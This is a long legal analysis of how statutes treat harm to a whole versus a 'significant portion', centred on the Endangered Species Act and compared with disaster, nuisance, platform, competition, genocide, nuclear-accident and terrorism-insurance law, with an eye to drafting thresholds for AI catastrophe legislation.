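### Ways to measure a portion

The most obvious way to measure a portion is by area. In 1979 the chief of the Fish and Wildlife Service's listing branch drafted guidelines that defined a significant portion as more than half of a species' range, counting both past and expected losses. A smaller share was enough if the species had a small range or if the loss would do unusual harm to its survival. *A Proposed Policy for Interpreting 'Significant Portion of Its Range'* (Vucetich, Bruskotter and colleagues, 2024) quotes these guidelines in support of its own percentage test. Congress's auditors suggested writing a similar definition into the Act, but according to Doan the Senate committee didn't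 adopt it.

Area is a poor measure of how much of a species is at risk when the animals are unevenly spread. The northern long-eared bat lives in 37 states and every Canadian province. By 2015 white-nose syndrome, an incurable fungal disease, had reached about 60 percent of its US range. The Service gave some weight to the other 40 percent, where the bat seemed stable. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Everson* (2020), Judge Emmet Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this reasoning because the Service's own findings showed that the bat had always been much scarcer in the uninfected area. If the infected area had once held 95 percent of the bats, for example, the uninfected 40 percent of the range would have held only 5 percent of them.

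Vucetich and colleagues point out that wolves are five times as dense in the Brooks Range of northern Alaska as in Wisconsin. A test that counts animals would therefore give a square mile of the Brooks Range five times the weight of one in Wisconsin. But wolves in Alaska can't control Wisconsin's deer, so a person who cares about Wisconsin's forests would reject that weighting.

A third approach is to consider what people or ecosystems would lose. The Act's findings list the aesthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational and scientific value of wildlife. The Interior Department's Solicitor, its chief lawyer, concluded in 2007 that the Secretary could consider these values when deciding which portions were significant. But nearly every place where people watch birds has some recreational value, so officials would still need a cut-off.

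The government has already lost one case because it set no cut-off, although the measure in that case was biological. In 2020 the Fish and Wildlife Service ended federal protection for gray wolves across the lower 48 states. It accepted that some groups of wolves contributed to the species' resilience and variety, but held that a contribution also had to be meaningful. A federal court in California overturned the decision in 2022 because the Service "has not provided any threshold for meaningfulness".

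Finally, officials can compare where a species lives now with where it used to live. Suppose a bear has disappeared from nine of its ten states but is thriving in the tenth. If "range" means current range, the nine empty states don't count, and the bear is safe throughout its range. The Services have favoured the current-range meaning since 2007, and two federal appeals courts have allowed it without requiring it.

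### Thirty percent of historical range

Vucetich and colleagues would make historical range the main test. Officials would map the range a species had before hunting, farming and other human pressures reduced it, then calculate the share the species no longer occupies. They would generally list the species as endangered if that share reached a fixed percentage, which Vucetich and colleagues suggest setting at 30 percent.

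Officials could use a lower figure for a species whose historical range was always small, or one that has thinned out without disappearing from many places. Meeting the percentage would be sufficient but not necessary, because officials could also find an area significant for another reason, such as its importance to the survival of the whole species.

The flat-tailed horned lizard from *Norton* shows how the choice of threshold can change a species' legal status. The lizard had lost about 34 percent of its historical range, so a 30 percent threshold would normally make it endangered, a higher status than the government ever proposed for it. Neither a 40 percent threshold nor the "more than half" test from 1979 would cover the lizard, unless officials applied one of the exceptions.

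The 30 percent figure comes from opinion surveys. Researchers asked a representative sample of 909 American residents how much loss of historical range was acceptable, and how much a species should lose before federal law protects it. Most chose less than 30 percent, and liberals and conservatives gave similar answers. In a separate survey of 459 conservation scholars, three-quarters put the acceptable loss at 40 percent or less. Vucetich and colleagues take 30 percent to be the typical expert's view as well.

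Settling the meaning of a statute by survey is unusual, but the article has a reasonable defence. Science can estimate how much range a species has lost, but not how much loss is too much. That is a judgement, and the public's views seem relevant to it. The surveys are weaker evidence for a precise figure, because the questions to the public didn't mention what protection would cost landowners or taxpayers. People might accept more loss if the questions included those costs.

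The proposal also has to fit the words of the Act, which covers a species that "is in danger of extinction" in a significant portion of its range. A species that vanished from Ohio in 1900 is no longer in danger there. Berzon's opinion in *Norton* supports the proposal because she included areas that a species had already lost, but courts have since let the Services define range as current range. Vucetich and colleagues reply that "current range" could include empty places that the species would reoccupy if officials removed the threats. They admit that this is an awkward use of English, and a sceptical judge would probably treat those places as historical range.

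### Protection in the portion or everywhere

A low threshold is much easier to accept if crossing it has only local effects. Doan, who wrote his article as a law student at Yale, therefore separates two questions. The first is whether a portion is significant only if the whole species depends on it. The second is whether danger in a significant portion leads to protection in that portion alone or everywhere. He chooses the most protective of the four combinations, in which a portion can be significant even if the species doesn't depend on it, and danger there leads to protection for the whole species.

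For the horned lizard, officials would start with a portion such as the private desert land where it faced the most development. They would decide whether that land was significant, using any definition except one based on the risk to the species as a whole, which Doan's framework rules out. Officials would then ask whether the lizard was in danger of dying out on the private land. If it was, they would have to protect every flat-tailed horned lizard, including any that were thriving on public land.

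Doan bases his case for protecting the whole species on the Act's text. The Act protects species, and it defines "species" to include subspecies and distinct population segments of vertebrates, but not portions of a range. An endangered species must first be a species, much as the Supreme Court held in 2018 that "critical habitat" must first be habitat. Doan adds that Congress would not have needed to create distinct population segments in 1978 if the Services could already list a portion separately. This argument is weaker, because the 1973 definition, which he quotes, already covered some local groups of animals. But that definition supports his broader point that Congress dealt with smaller units when it defined "species".

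The Solicitor's 2007 opinion reached the opposite conclusion. It treated danger in a significant portion as a separate ground for listing, but limited the Act's protection to that portion. (Doan describes the opinion at one point as endorsing the dependence reading. The passage that Vucetich and colleagues quote calls the phrase "a substantive standard", which suggests otherwise.)

The Solicitor had some good evidence for this view. The Act requires the official list to specify "over what portion of its range" each species is endangered or threatened. In 1973 Senator John Tunney told the Senate that an animal might be endangered in most states but overpopulated in others, where the Secretary could reduce or remove its protection. The same year, an Interior official told a House subcommittee that the department's bill would allow hunting where an animal was safe and protect it where it was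 at risk.

Two district courts rejected the opinion in 2010 despite these arguments, and in 2011 the Services themselves described the requirement to specify a portion as a matter of bookkeeping. Vucetich and colleagues report that the opinion had also met strong public opposition by the time the department withdrew it that year.

For four years, the government accepted that a portion could count in its own right, provided that protection applied only within that portion. When the courts ruled out such limited protection, the Services went back to asking whether the whole species depended on the portion.

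### The bat and the conch

In *Everson*, Sullivan considered whether the Services could ignore the partial-harm clause once they had found some danger to the whole. In 2013 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed listing the long-eared bat as endangered, but in April 2015 it listed the bat as threatened instead. White-nose syndrome had reduced the bat's numbers in the northeast by about 96 percent. The Service expected the disease to spread through the bat's entire range within 8 to 13 years, but concluded that the species was not yet on the brink of extinction, partly because several million bats might remain.

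The Service then stopped, as the 2014 policy required, and did not ask whether the bat was already endangered in a significant portion of its range. The conservation groups that sued counted at least 13 other listing decisions in which the Services had skipped the same question.

Sullivan held that the Act requires the Services to ask whether a species that is threatened throughout its range is also endangered in a significant portion of it. The Act provides four separate grounds for listing, because a species can be endangered or threatened, either throughout all of its range or in a significant portion of it. An endangered species gets stronger protection than a threatened one. The bat could be likely to reach the brink of extinction everywhere in ten years and already be there in the northeast. If the Services stopped after finding it threatened throughout its range, they would never learn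 whether it was entitled to the stronger protection.

The government's lawyers replied that a species can't be both threatened and endangered, and that two findings would confuse the public. Sullivan cited Tunney's speech as evidence that Congress expected that a species could meet both definitions. The speech is awkward support for Sullivan, because Tunney also wanted the Secretary to be able to vary protection from state to state, whereas Sullivan accepted that danger in a significant portion protects the whole species.

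The government also wanted to save money, but Sullivan answered that an agency can't disregard a statutory duty for budgetary reasons. He agreed with the conservation groups that the Services could still skip pointless work. For example, once they find that a species is endangered throughout its range, they don't need to ask whether it is threatened in some part of it.

Sullivan also found a procedural problem. In their draft policy, the Services had said they would list a species like the bat as endangered, and had asked for comments on whether this would give some species more protection than they needed. But they never told the public that they might respond by no longer looking at portions, and Sullivan held that people should have had a chance to comment on that.

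The court in *Everson* vacated the part of the policy that let the Services end their analysis early. The bat kept its threatened status while the Fish and Wildlife Service made a new decision.

Sullivan did not decide what "significant" means, because the groups hadn't challenged the definition. His reasoning is also consistent with a dependence reading, since a species could be threatened as a whole and already endangered in a portion vital to its survival. *Everson* therefore strongly supports considering the two clauses separately, but only modestly supports the view that a portion counts in its own right.

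Five months earlier, Judge Dabney Friedrich of the same court had decided a narrower case, *Friends of Animals v. Ross* (2019), about the queen conch, a large sea snail fished across the Caribbean for its meat. The National Marine Fisheries Service had refused to list the species in 2014 after finding no portion whose loss would endanger the rest. By the time the case was heard, the ruling in *Desert Survivors* had removed that definition of "significant" nationwide.

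The government argued that its mistake was harmless because its decision contained an alternative reason. It pointed to a single sentence, in which the agency wrote that no portion was so important that its loss would badly affect the growth, reproduction or survival of the species as a whole. Even this reason depended on a portion's effect on the whole species. Friedrich found that the government's lawyers had come up with the alternative-reason argument after the event. Their earlier brief had used the same sentence to show that the agency had followed the 2014 policy. She vacated the refusal to list the conch and sent the case back, without offering a definition of her own.

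### Is protecting the whole species excessive?

The practical objection to the independent reading is that a local threat can lead to restrictions on people hundreds of miles away. Critics raised this worry soon after the Act passed, and in 1979 they imagined the government listing squirrels that were in trouble in only one park.

Supporters can answer that a park isn't a significant portion. Under the 30 percent test, a squirrel would normally have to disappear from nearly a third of its historical range to qualify as endangered. This excludes the most trivial cases, but the test would still cover a great many species. Vucetich and colleagues report that most of the land vertebrates whose range loss scientists have studied are gone from about two-thirds or more of their historical range. More than half of the studied species would therefore qualify as endangered, including some that are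 nowhere near extinction.

The article accepts that its test would leave many species under protection indefinitely and that money would run short. Most people in the public survey said that when funds are limited, the government should give every endangered species minimal protection and add more when it can. But minimal protection includes a ban on killing or harming the animals, which could still restrict a builder in Montana even if the frogs there are doing well.

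Distinct population segments offer a better answer for vertebrates. If Oregon's frogs qualify as one, the Services can list them without listing Montana's. Under existing policy, an international border can help define a population if the two countries manage the species differently. Vucetich and colleagues would extend this to state borders, for instance where one state allows far more hunting than its neighbour. The population would still have to be important to the species, and a Senate report told the Services to list population segments sparingly.

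Some of the drawback therefore remains. Doan concedes that protecting a species only where it faces a threat "may be a better policy", but he thinks the wording of the Act rules it out. His concession matters more for future statutes. A legislature that wanted to protect part of an electricity grid could let a regulator switch off a dangerous AI model in the northern region and leave it running in the other four. The legislature could then reasonably set a much lower threshold for harm to a portion.

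### Does "all" still add anything?

The other main objection is that the words "all or" are redundant if danger in any large portion is enough. This is the reverse of the objection that defeated the 2014 policy.

The percentage test largely avoids this, because the two clauses measure different things. "A significant portion" covers ground the species has already lost, while "all" covers the risk of complete extinction. If a newly arrived rat could wipe out a snail that still lives all over its small island, the snail qualifies only under "all", because it has lost no range. A wolf that has lost half of its historical range but is secure in the rest qualifies only under "a significant portion". Both clauses therefore pass the deletion test from *Pulsifer*, but only if "in danger of extinction" is stretched to cover places where the species is already gone.

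Doan wants a definition that leaves some species covered by only one of the clauses, but his framework makes this harder. His test is whether the members still living in a portion are in danger. If both clauses require the same level of danger, a species that is in danger as a whole is also in danger in each of its significant portions.

"All" then matters only for a species that has no significant portion. A fish that lives in a single desert spring is a plausible example, since no part of the spring may be important enough to count by itself. Without the word "all", the fish would lose its protection unless a court counted the whole spring as a portion. Such cases exist because many rare species live in one small place.

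The Act's history provides another reply. Its predecessors of 1966 and 1969 protected only species that faced worldwide extinction. In 1973 Congress kept that category and added species in danger of extinction in a significant portion of their range. Legislators who broaden a law often leave the old words in place, even when the new ones cover the same cases. The independent reading may make the old words redundant, but the dependence reading leaves little or no effect to the words Congress added to change the law. If a court must accept some redundancy, it has better reason to accept it in the old words.

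### The test after the loss of deference

The Fish and Wildlife Service has struggled to replace the 2014 definition. In its 2020 rule on wolves, it wrote that it had "not yet determined the best way to interpret 'significant'" after *Desert Survivors*. The 2022 ruling then rejected the approach the Service had used in the meantime. Vucetich and colleagues count five interpretations between 2001 and 2020, each of which a court rejected or the Service abandoned. Their account ends with the 2022 ruling, and the available evidence does not show which test the Services apply in 2026.

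Any new definition will be harder to defend after *Loper Bright*. The Services often lost even under *Chevron*, when courts generally agreed the phrase was ambiguous.

The main holding in *Everson* should survive the change. Sullivan first held that the text was clear and that the Services had to follow it, then offered a second argument in case the phrase was ambiguous. A judge who agrees with him about the text would reach the same result today.

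The Services' history of five interpretations will not help them either, since *Everson* shows the value of consistency. Sullivan declined to defer under *Chevron* to the Fish and Wildlife Service's view that "in danger of extinction" means "on the brink of extinction", but he accepted it because he found it persuasive. The Service said it had applied the phrase consistently for more than 37 years, and its reading matched what Tunney had told the Senate.

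A 30 percent rule now looks more vulnerable than it did when Vucetich and colleagues proposed it. They compare it to the federal limit on lead in workplace air, 50 micrograms per cubic metre averaged over eight hours. But Congress expressly told the Labor Department to set limits for toxic substances at work, and the Endangered Species Act has no equivalent instruction about "significant". The Act does require the Secretary to publish guidelines for carrying out the listing process. Government lawyers could argue that this includes the power to choose a percentage, but that would be a lot to derive from such a general instruction.

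Doan's argument is in a stronger position because he claims that the text itself requires protection for the whole species, and he doesn't ask a court to defer to anyone. When he wrote, judges who rejected an agency's definition usually sent the matter back to the agency instead of choosing a definition themselves. Under *Loper Bright*, they have more reason to say what the phrase means, though they may well disagree, as lower courts did before 2024. For example, the appeals court that decided *Norton* later accepted, without comment, a decision about cutthroat trout based on a portion's importance to the survival of the whole population. The Supreme Court has never interpreted the phrase.

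## Other laws that name both a whole and a part

Laws on disasters, nuisances, online platforms, competition and genocide also name both a whole and a part, and in most of them the partial-harm clause has a clear meaning of its own. The trouble with "all or a significant portion" could therefore come from wildlife law rather than from naming both in one statute.

### Three levels of disaster

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the federal government to plan for very large disasters, including threats from emerging technologies. Its definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, have three levels:

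- A catastrophic incident is a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption "in an area".
- Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".
- Existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

None of them includes a number. An "area" could be a county or a continent, and the definition of a catastrophic incident allows for a sustained national impact.

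The levels overlap. Extinction would harm civilization, so every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, and a global disaster would also affect any number of areas. Congress still attached different duties to the first two levels. Officials must write a strategy for helping civilians affected by catastrophic incidents, and they must assess global catastrophic risk. If Congress deleted either definition, one of those duties would rely on an undefined term.

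The third level has less effect. Every ten years, the Secretary of Homeland Security must send Congress a report on "global catastrophic and existential risk". The U.S. Code requires separate estimates of likelihood and consequences, but it does not require a separate estimate for each level, so the Secretary could apparently give one combined figure without stating how much of it is the risk of extinction. If Congress deleted existential risk from the Act, the report would still have to cover extinction, because it is the most extreme harm to civilization.

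### How "destroy" left the bill

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the original bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, in June 2022. Its middle level covered events that would "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilization. Its lowest level was national, because it required damage to several levels of US critical infrastructure. In August, a Senate committee replaced the infrastructure test with the test about disasters in an area, but kept the word "destroy".

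The word was still in the text that Peters and Portman offered on October 11 as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2022), but it was gone when the Act became law on December 23 as part of that year's defense legislation.

Congress also changed the neighbouring definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats". The Senate's versions included threats that could destroy civilization or lead to human extinction. The enacted definition covers the failure or destruction of critical infrastructure and significant harm to civilization. It omits extinction, although the defined term still contains the word "existential".

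The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), doesn't explain either change. It came out ten days before the Act became law, but it accompanied the version that still had "destroy", and its summary of the bill uses the word. It lists the defined terms without discussing their wording. Negotiators may have thought "destroy" was redundant, or too alarming for a defense bill, but the available evidence supports neither guess.

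The deletion probably has no legal effect, since an event that destroyed civilization would also significantly harm it. A lawyer could argue that Congress deleted the word to exclude total destruction. Under that reading, a disaster that ended every government on Earth but left a million survivors would be too severe for the middle level and not severe enough for the top one. Congress is very unlikely to have wanted officials to leave such a disaster out of their preparations.

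### How RAND applied the levels

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the first assessment under the Act from a research centre run by RAND, a think tank. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) studied six threats, including AI, nuclear war and asteroids. They found it useful to add civilization collapse between catastrophe and extinction. By this they mean a fairly rapid breakdown of social and political order, generally with mass death and economic decline, which is more or less the outcome that "destroy" used to cover.

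They sort deaths into four bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". They also grade damage to ecosystems, instability in economies and governments, and lost human capabilities by intensity, geographic extent and duration. In their view, a disaster that killed relatively few people could still be catastrophic if it brought civil society to a halt.

This approach works well for asteroids. One about 30 metres across could devastate a city, and arrives roughly once a century. One 300 metres across could devastate a country, and arrives about every 100,000 years. At 3,000 metres the damage would be global, which happens about every 10 million years. The approach is poorly suited to AI because there is little evidence about how likely or how severe an AI catastrophe would be. Willis and colleagues suggest that society could collapse slowly as people build AI into critical infrastructure.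 They count such slow harm as global catastrophic risk, though the statute covers only "events or incidents".

The assessment also includes very different thresholds for a catastrophe. One definition, which it uses alongside other measures, starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. As Willis and colleagues point out, cancer kills about 10 million people every year, so the definition must implicitly be limited to sudden or new events. The climate chapter, which Pielke quotes at length in *Global Existential Risks*, discusses a threshold of 25 percent of the population. That is about 2 billion people worldwide, or 200 times the other figure. It is about 80 million people in the United States alone, so the same percentage could define both a national catastrophe and a global one.

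A bigger difficulty for lawmakers is that nobody can reliably tell catastrophe, collapse and extinction apart in advance. Willis and colleagues have low confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would turn into a collapse, or a collapse into extinction. Even extinction has more than one definition, since some researchers would use the term once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

This uncertainty matters little in a planning law, because officials can prepare for several levels at once. It would matter much more if one level required a report and the next a shutdown order. No court appears to have interpreted the three definitions, and no company has much reason to contest them while they only create work for the government, so the Act is poor evidence of how the levels would hold up in court. It is still good evidence that separate duties can give overlapping levels separate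 purposes.

### Public nuisance in California

Courts have had far more time to interpret public nuisance law. Under section 3480 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, a nuisance is public if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons". It must affect them at the same time, but not necessarily to the same extent. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a typical example, and the authorities can sue to stop it.

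The second clause depends on how many people are affected, whatever share of the community they make up. Five hundred people would be about 0.01 percent of the population of Los Angeles but could still be a considerable number. In *Birke v. Oakwood Worldwide* (2009), a state appeals court let a young girl with asthma sue over second-hand smoke in the outdoor areas of her apartment complex. The affected group was the complex's tenants and guests, and the court didn't ask whether the smoke endangered the surrounding city.

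The leading decision is *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997). San Jose sought an injunction against alleged gang members who had taken over Rocksprings, a neighbourhood of four square blocks where frightened residents stayed indoors. The California Supreme Court upheld the two provisions it reviewed, one of which barred the defendants from appearing in public together in Rocksprings. The court explained that an interference with the public is a public nuisance only if it is both substantial and unreasonable. This requirement excludes minor irritations, so the phrase "considerable number" doesn't have to exclude them.

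The partial-harm clause clearly has its own meaning here, but the whole-community clause looks redundant. Under California's standard jury instruction, which doesn't mention entire communities, jurors decide only whether the condition affected "a substantial number of people at the same time". The whole-community clause could still matter in a very small place. If a leaking tank poisons the well of a hamlet with nine residents, it affects the entire community even if nine is not a considerable number.

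Nuisance law also covers harm that is spread over many places. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The paint was in many separate houses across ten cities and counties, but the court treated it as one public nuisance. Under the single-incident rule in California's AI law, a developer could much more easily argue that such harms are separate.

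An AI statute couldn't adopt the nuisance-law phrase "any considerable number of persons" unchanged. A judge in a nuisance case can usually hear from people the problem already affects and can adjust the order later, while a regulator who wants to prevent an AI disaster has only forecasts. The phrase would also set a very low threshold for a catastrophe if the residents of an apartment complex can meet it.

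### The EU's crisis power over online platforms

The partial-harm clause in the EU's Digital Services Act looks more like one for AI. Article 36 applies when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health "in the Union or in significant parts of it". Legislators added the article in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine raised fears about wartime propaganda. The Act's preamble gives war, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples of such circumstances.

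In such a crisis, the European Commission can order the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat, and to take steps to reduce any contribution. The Commission first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators. The platforms choose the specific steps. The order can last up to three months and can be extended once, by up to three more.

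The Act doesn't define "significant parts". Elsewhere, it counts a platform as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes enough. Legislators could have used a similar percentage in the crisis clause but didn't, which suggests that "significant" refers to importance as well as size. A threat to a small country on the EU's border might therefore qualify.

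The clause does not require the whole EU to be in danger, so an earthquake that affected only Greece could be enough. A court would have little reason to accept a platform's argument that the plural "parts" excludes a crisis in just one country. The reference to the whole Union might still help with harm that is spread thinly. If contaminated medicine killed 100 people in each of the 27 member states, officials might see no serious threat in any one country but a serious one across the EU. However, they could also apply the clause by treating many countries together as "significant parts", so the reference to the whole Union adds very little.

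The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 yet, and no leading decision interprets it. The clause also leaves the decision to a regulator, whose response must be proportionate and temporary. Leaving "significant parts" undefined would be riskier in a law that let officials switch off an AI model indefinitely.

### A substantial part of the European market

EU competition law has decades of decisions on a similar phrase. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position "within the internal market or in a substantial part of it" if the abuse may affect trade between member states.

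In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the European Court of Justice explained how to decide whether a territory is large enough. Judges must consider how much of the product people make and consume there, as well as the habits and economic opportunities of buyers and sellers. Belgium and Luxembourg together qualified, although Belgium consumed only about 5 or 6 percent of the sugar in what was then the European Community. Because the test measures trade, a small area with a lot of trade can count for more than a large area with little. Judges don't have to show that harm to the Belgian sugar market would harm the European one.

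The court went much further in the *Port of Genoa* case of 1991. An Italian steel company had imported a shipload of steel from Germany. The crew could have unloaded it, but the importer had to use a local company with exclusive rights, whose workers went on strike. The court held that the market for dock work in this one port could be a substantial part of the common market, given the port's volume of traffic and its importance to Italy's sea trade as a whole. Genoa's importance to Italy was therefore enough, without proof that the rest of Europe depended on it.

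Several small areas can also add up to a substantial part of a market. In *La Crespelle* (1994), French law gave each cattle-insemination centre a monopoly in its own district. No single district was likely to be a substantial part of the European market, but the monopolies together covered all of France, and the court treated them as a dominant position in a substantial part of that market.

A company that dominated the entire internal market would also dominate a substantial part of it, so the whole-market clause is close to redundant. No one seems to object to the redundancy. The same prohibition applies either way, and the Commission bases fines on the company's sales in the affected area, so a company that abuses its position across the EU will generally face a larger fine than one that does so in a single port.

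In Article 102, "substantial part" describes where a company has power, and whether the company has abused that power is a separate, later question. The phrase also helps decide which disputes fall under EU law and which under national law. That is a reason to read it broadly, but the reason doesn't apply to a clause about catastrophe. An AI law that treated every important port as a significant portion of the economy could apply to a week of disruption at a single port.

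### Genocide "in whole or in part"

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as killing people or committing certain other acts with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part". Judges have required the part to be substantial, because a literal reading would count even two people as a part, and a racist who planned to murder two neighbours could then be planning genocide.

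The leading decision concerns Radislav Krstić, a general in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed at least 7,000 Muslim men and boys. About 40,000 of Bosnia's 1.4 million Muslims, or 2.9 percent, had been living in the enclave. In 2004, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that these 40,000 people were a substantial part of the Bosnian Muslims. The judges convicted Krstić of aiding and abetting genocide and sentenced him to 35 years in prison.

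The judges first considered the size of the part, both in absolute numbers and relative to the whole group. They then considered its prominence, including whether it was emblematic of the group or essential to the group's survival. They also considered where the perpetrators had the power to act, since a local commander can't realistically plan to destroy people on another continent. Srebrenica's Muslims were few, but the United Nations had promised to protect the town, and its fall showed all Bosnian Muslims how vulnerable they were.

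This falls between the two readings of the Endangered Species Act. The part must be "significant enough to have an impact on the group as a whole", so its size alone may not decide whether it qualifies. A part that is essential to the group's survival has a stronger claim to be substantial, but a part can qualify even if it isn't essential. In the example of an electricity grid with five regions, the northern region could count because it supplies the capital's hospitals, even if the other four regions would keep running without it.

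The judges also thought that control of the Srebrenica area mattered to the survival of the Bosnian Muslim people, so the town might have qualified without the test's compromise, on something close to a dependence reading. The International Court of Justice adopted the requirement of a substantial part in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, which also concerned Srebrenica. It's still hard to predict how much impact on the whole is enough to make a part substantial when the survival of the whole isn't at stake.

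Krstić's lawyers also argued that the killers had targeted only men of military age, which made the victims a part of a part. The men who died were about 0.5 percent of Bosnian Muslims. The judges replied that the relevant part was the entire Muslim community of Srebrenica, and that killing its men was evidence of an intent to destroy that community. Drafters should expect a similar dispute if an AI model endangered intensive-care patients in one region, who might be all of the region's most vulnerable patients but a tiny share of the country's population.

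Congress took a stricter view when it made genocide a federal crime in 1988. US law requires an intent to destroy a group "in whole or in substantial part", and defines a substantial part as one so numerous that its loss would cause "the destruction of the group as a viable entity within the nation". Under this dependence reading, 2.9 percent of a group might well not count as substantial.

The US definition shows that a dependence reading doesn't have to make the partial-harm clause redundant. The whole-group clause requires a plan to destroy everyone, while the partial-harm clause requires only a plan to destroy enough of the group that it can't continue as a community. A killer who plans to leave scattered survivors may therefore meet the second requirement but not the first. The difference resembles the one between human extinction and the collapse of civilization. The whole-group clause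 is still redundant, because anyone who intends to destroy all of a group also intends to destroy a substantial part of it.

Intent is the main limit of the analogy. In genocide law, the "part" is what the perpetrator means to destroy, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the perpetrator succeeded. An AI developer who carelessly releases a dangerous model doesn't mean to destroy any part of the population, so a court would have to measure the portion by actual or likely harm.

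### What the working pairs share

In the nuisance, platform and competition laws, the partial-harm clause has its own measure (people, threatened territory or trade). None of them requires proof that the whole is in danger. Judges have also accepted small parts, about 5 or 6 percent of the sugar market in *Suiker Unie* and 2.9 percent of a population in *Krstić*, far less than the 30 percent that some conservation scholars propose for species.

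Other requirements make these low thresholds tolerable. California prosecutors must show that a nuisance is substantial and unreasonable, and the Commission must show a serious threat under the Digital Services Act or an abuse under Article 102. In genocide cases, prosecutors must prove intent to destroy the group, which is notoriously hard.

The remedies also tend to be limited to the place where the harm occurred or the people who caused it. The injunction in *Acuna* restricted the gang members only within Rocksprings, and a genocide conviction punishes the person responsible, however large the group. Governments have therefore had much less reason to read these partial-harm clauses narrowly than the Services had under the Endangered Species Act, where listing protects the whole species.

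In all four of the laws other than the disaster act, the words about the whole add little or nothing to the words about the part. American courts might object under the rule against surplusage, and European and international judges also try to give every term some effect. But the legal consequence is generally the same whether the harm is total or partial. A polluter gains nothing by proving that "an entire community" is redundant, because the pollution is still a public nuisance if it affects a considerable number of people. If an AI law required a report for partial harm and a shutdown for total harm, however, a developer would have a strong reason to argue about the boundary between them.

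## Whether fixed thresholds apply when harm occurs

A clear threshold can still fail to cover the kind of disaster legislators had in mind. Supporters of fixed counts and supporters of qualitative standards disagree about how serious this problem is, and two older US statutes that rely on numerical thresholds provide some evidence. Congress passed one to help the victims of nuclear accidents and the other to share the cost of terrorist attacks, but each failed to apply to a well-known event of the kind it was written for.

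### Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act governs compensation for nuclear accidents. People who sue after an accident may have to prove that the plant's operator was negligent, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The declaration also gives them more time to sue and prevents the operator from arguing that they contributed to their own injuries. They must still prove what they lost and that the accident caused it.

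The NRC can make this declaration only if an accident causes both substantial radiation and substantial damage outside the plant's site. The current rules, in the eCFR's *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, set numerical thresholds for both. An accident meets the radiation test if it exposed someone offsite, or could have, to more than 20 rems (a unit of radiation dose) across the whole body, 30 to the thyroid or 60 to the skin. It also meets the test if it caused enough contamination of 100 square metres of offsite property.

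An accident that passes the radiation test must then meet one of these measures of damage:

- five people offsite die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical signs of injury
- one person suffers $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers $5 million
- at least 50 people suffer $5,000 each, and the total is at least $1 million

The dollar figures date from 1968, and the NRC has never adjusted them for inflation.

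On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down. The governor advised some people within five miles to leave, and the accident alarmed the whole country. But little radiation escaped. According to the NRC's *Determination* (1980), the most exposed person probably received about 75 millirems, less than 1/250 of the whole-body threshold.

The NRC's staff also used measurements to calculate the highest doses that anyone could conceivably have received. These were about one-fourteenth of the threshold for the whole body and less than one-sixth of the threshold for skin. Lawyers for local residents claimed that a child who stayed downwind at the site boundary throughout the 43 days of iodine releases would have reached the thyroid threshold, but the commissioners found this scenario unrealistic.

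In April 1980 the commissioners decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, though they admitted that it was "extraordinary" in the everyday sense of the word. They made no finding about damage because the accident had already failed to meet the radiation test. The residents' lawsuits continued under ordinary state and federal law, without the special help the Act would have given them.

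Supporters of fixed thresholds can fairly say that the test worked, because it was about radiation and nobody outside the plant received a large dose. But the accident also revealed a flaw in the rules, which assume that an accident is extremely unlikely to pass the damage test without also passing the radiation test. After Three Mile Island, the NRC accepted that this wasn't necessarily true, because a severe accident could force a costly evacuation while releasing very little radiation. The damage test counts the cost of avoiding exposure, but officials apply it only if the radiation test has been passed.

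The numerical thresholds were meant to let officials act soon after an accident, but the ruling took more than a year. The commissioners also still had to use judgement. They treated the radiation levels as "a guide for the meaning of 'substantial'" and would have accepted reasonable estimates that came close enough. They also had to decide when the accident ended. The radiation test covers an event made up of "one or more related happenings", so they counted the releases from March 28 to May 9 together and treated any later ones as separate. The single-incident rule in California's SB 53 would raise the same question, but the law doesn't mention related events.

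The commissioners promised to re-examine the criteria, and one of them thought the radiation levels were already outdated and too relaxed. The NRC later proposed changes but was withdrawing them by 2000. That October, the consumer group Public Citizen announced in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that the NRC had rejected its 1979 petition to declare the accident extraordinary.

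### The Boston Marathon bombing

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, most insurers stopped covering terrorism. Congress then passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses this cover and commits the government to sharing large losses. The Act applies only to attacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies, and nobody can challenge the Secretary's decision in court. The Secretary must find that the attackers meant to coerce civilians or influence the government. The U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* also bars the Secretary from certifying an attack that causes $5 million or less in property and casualty insurance losses.

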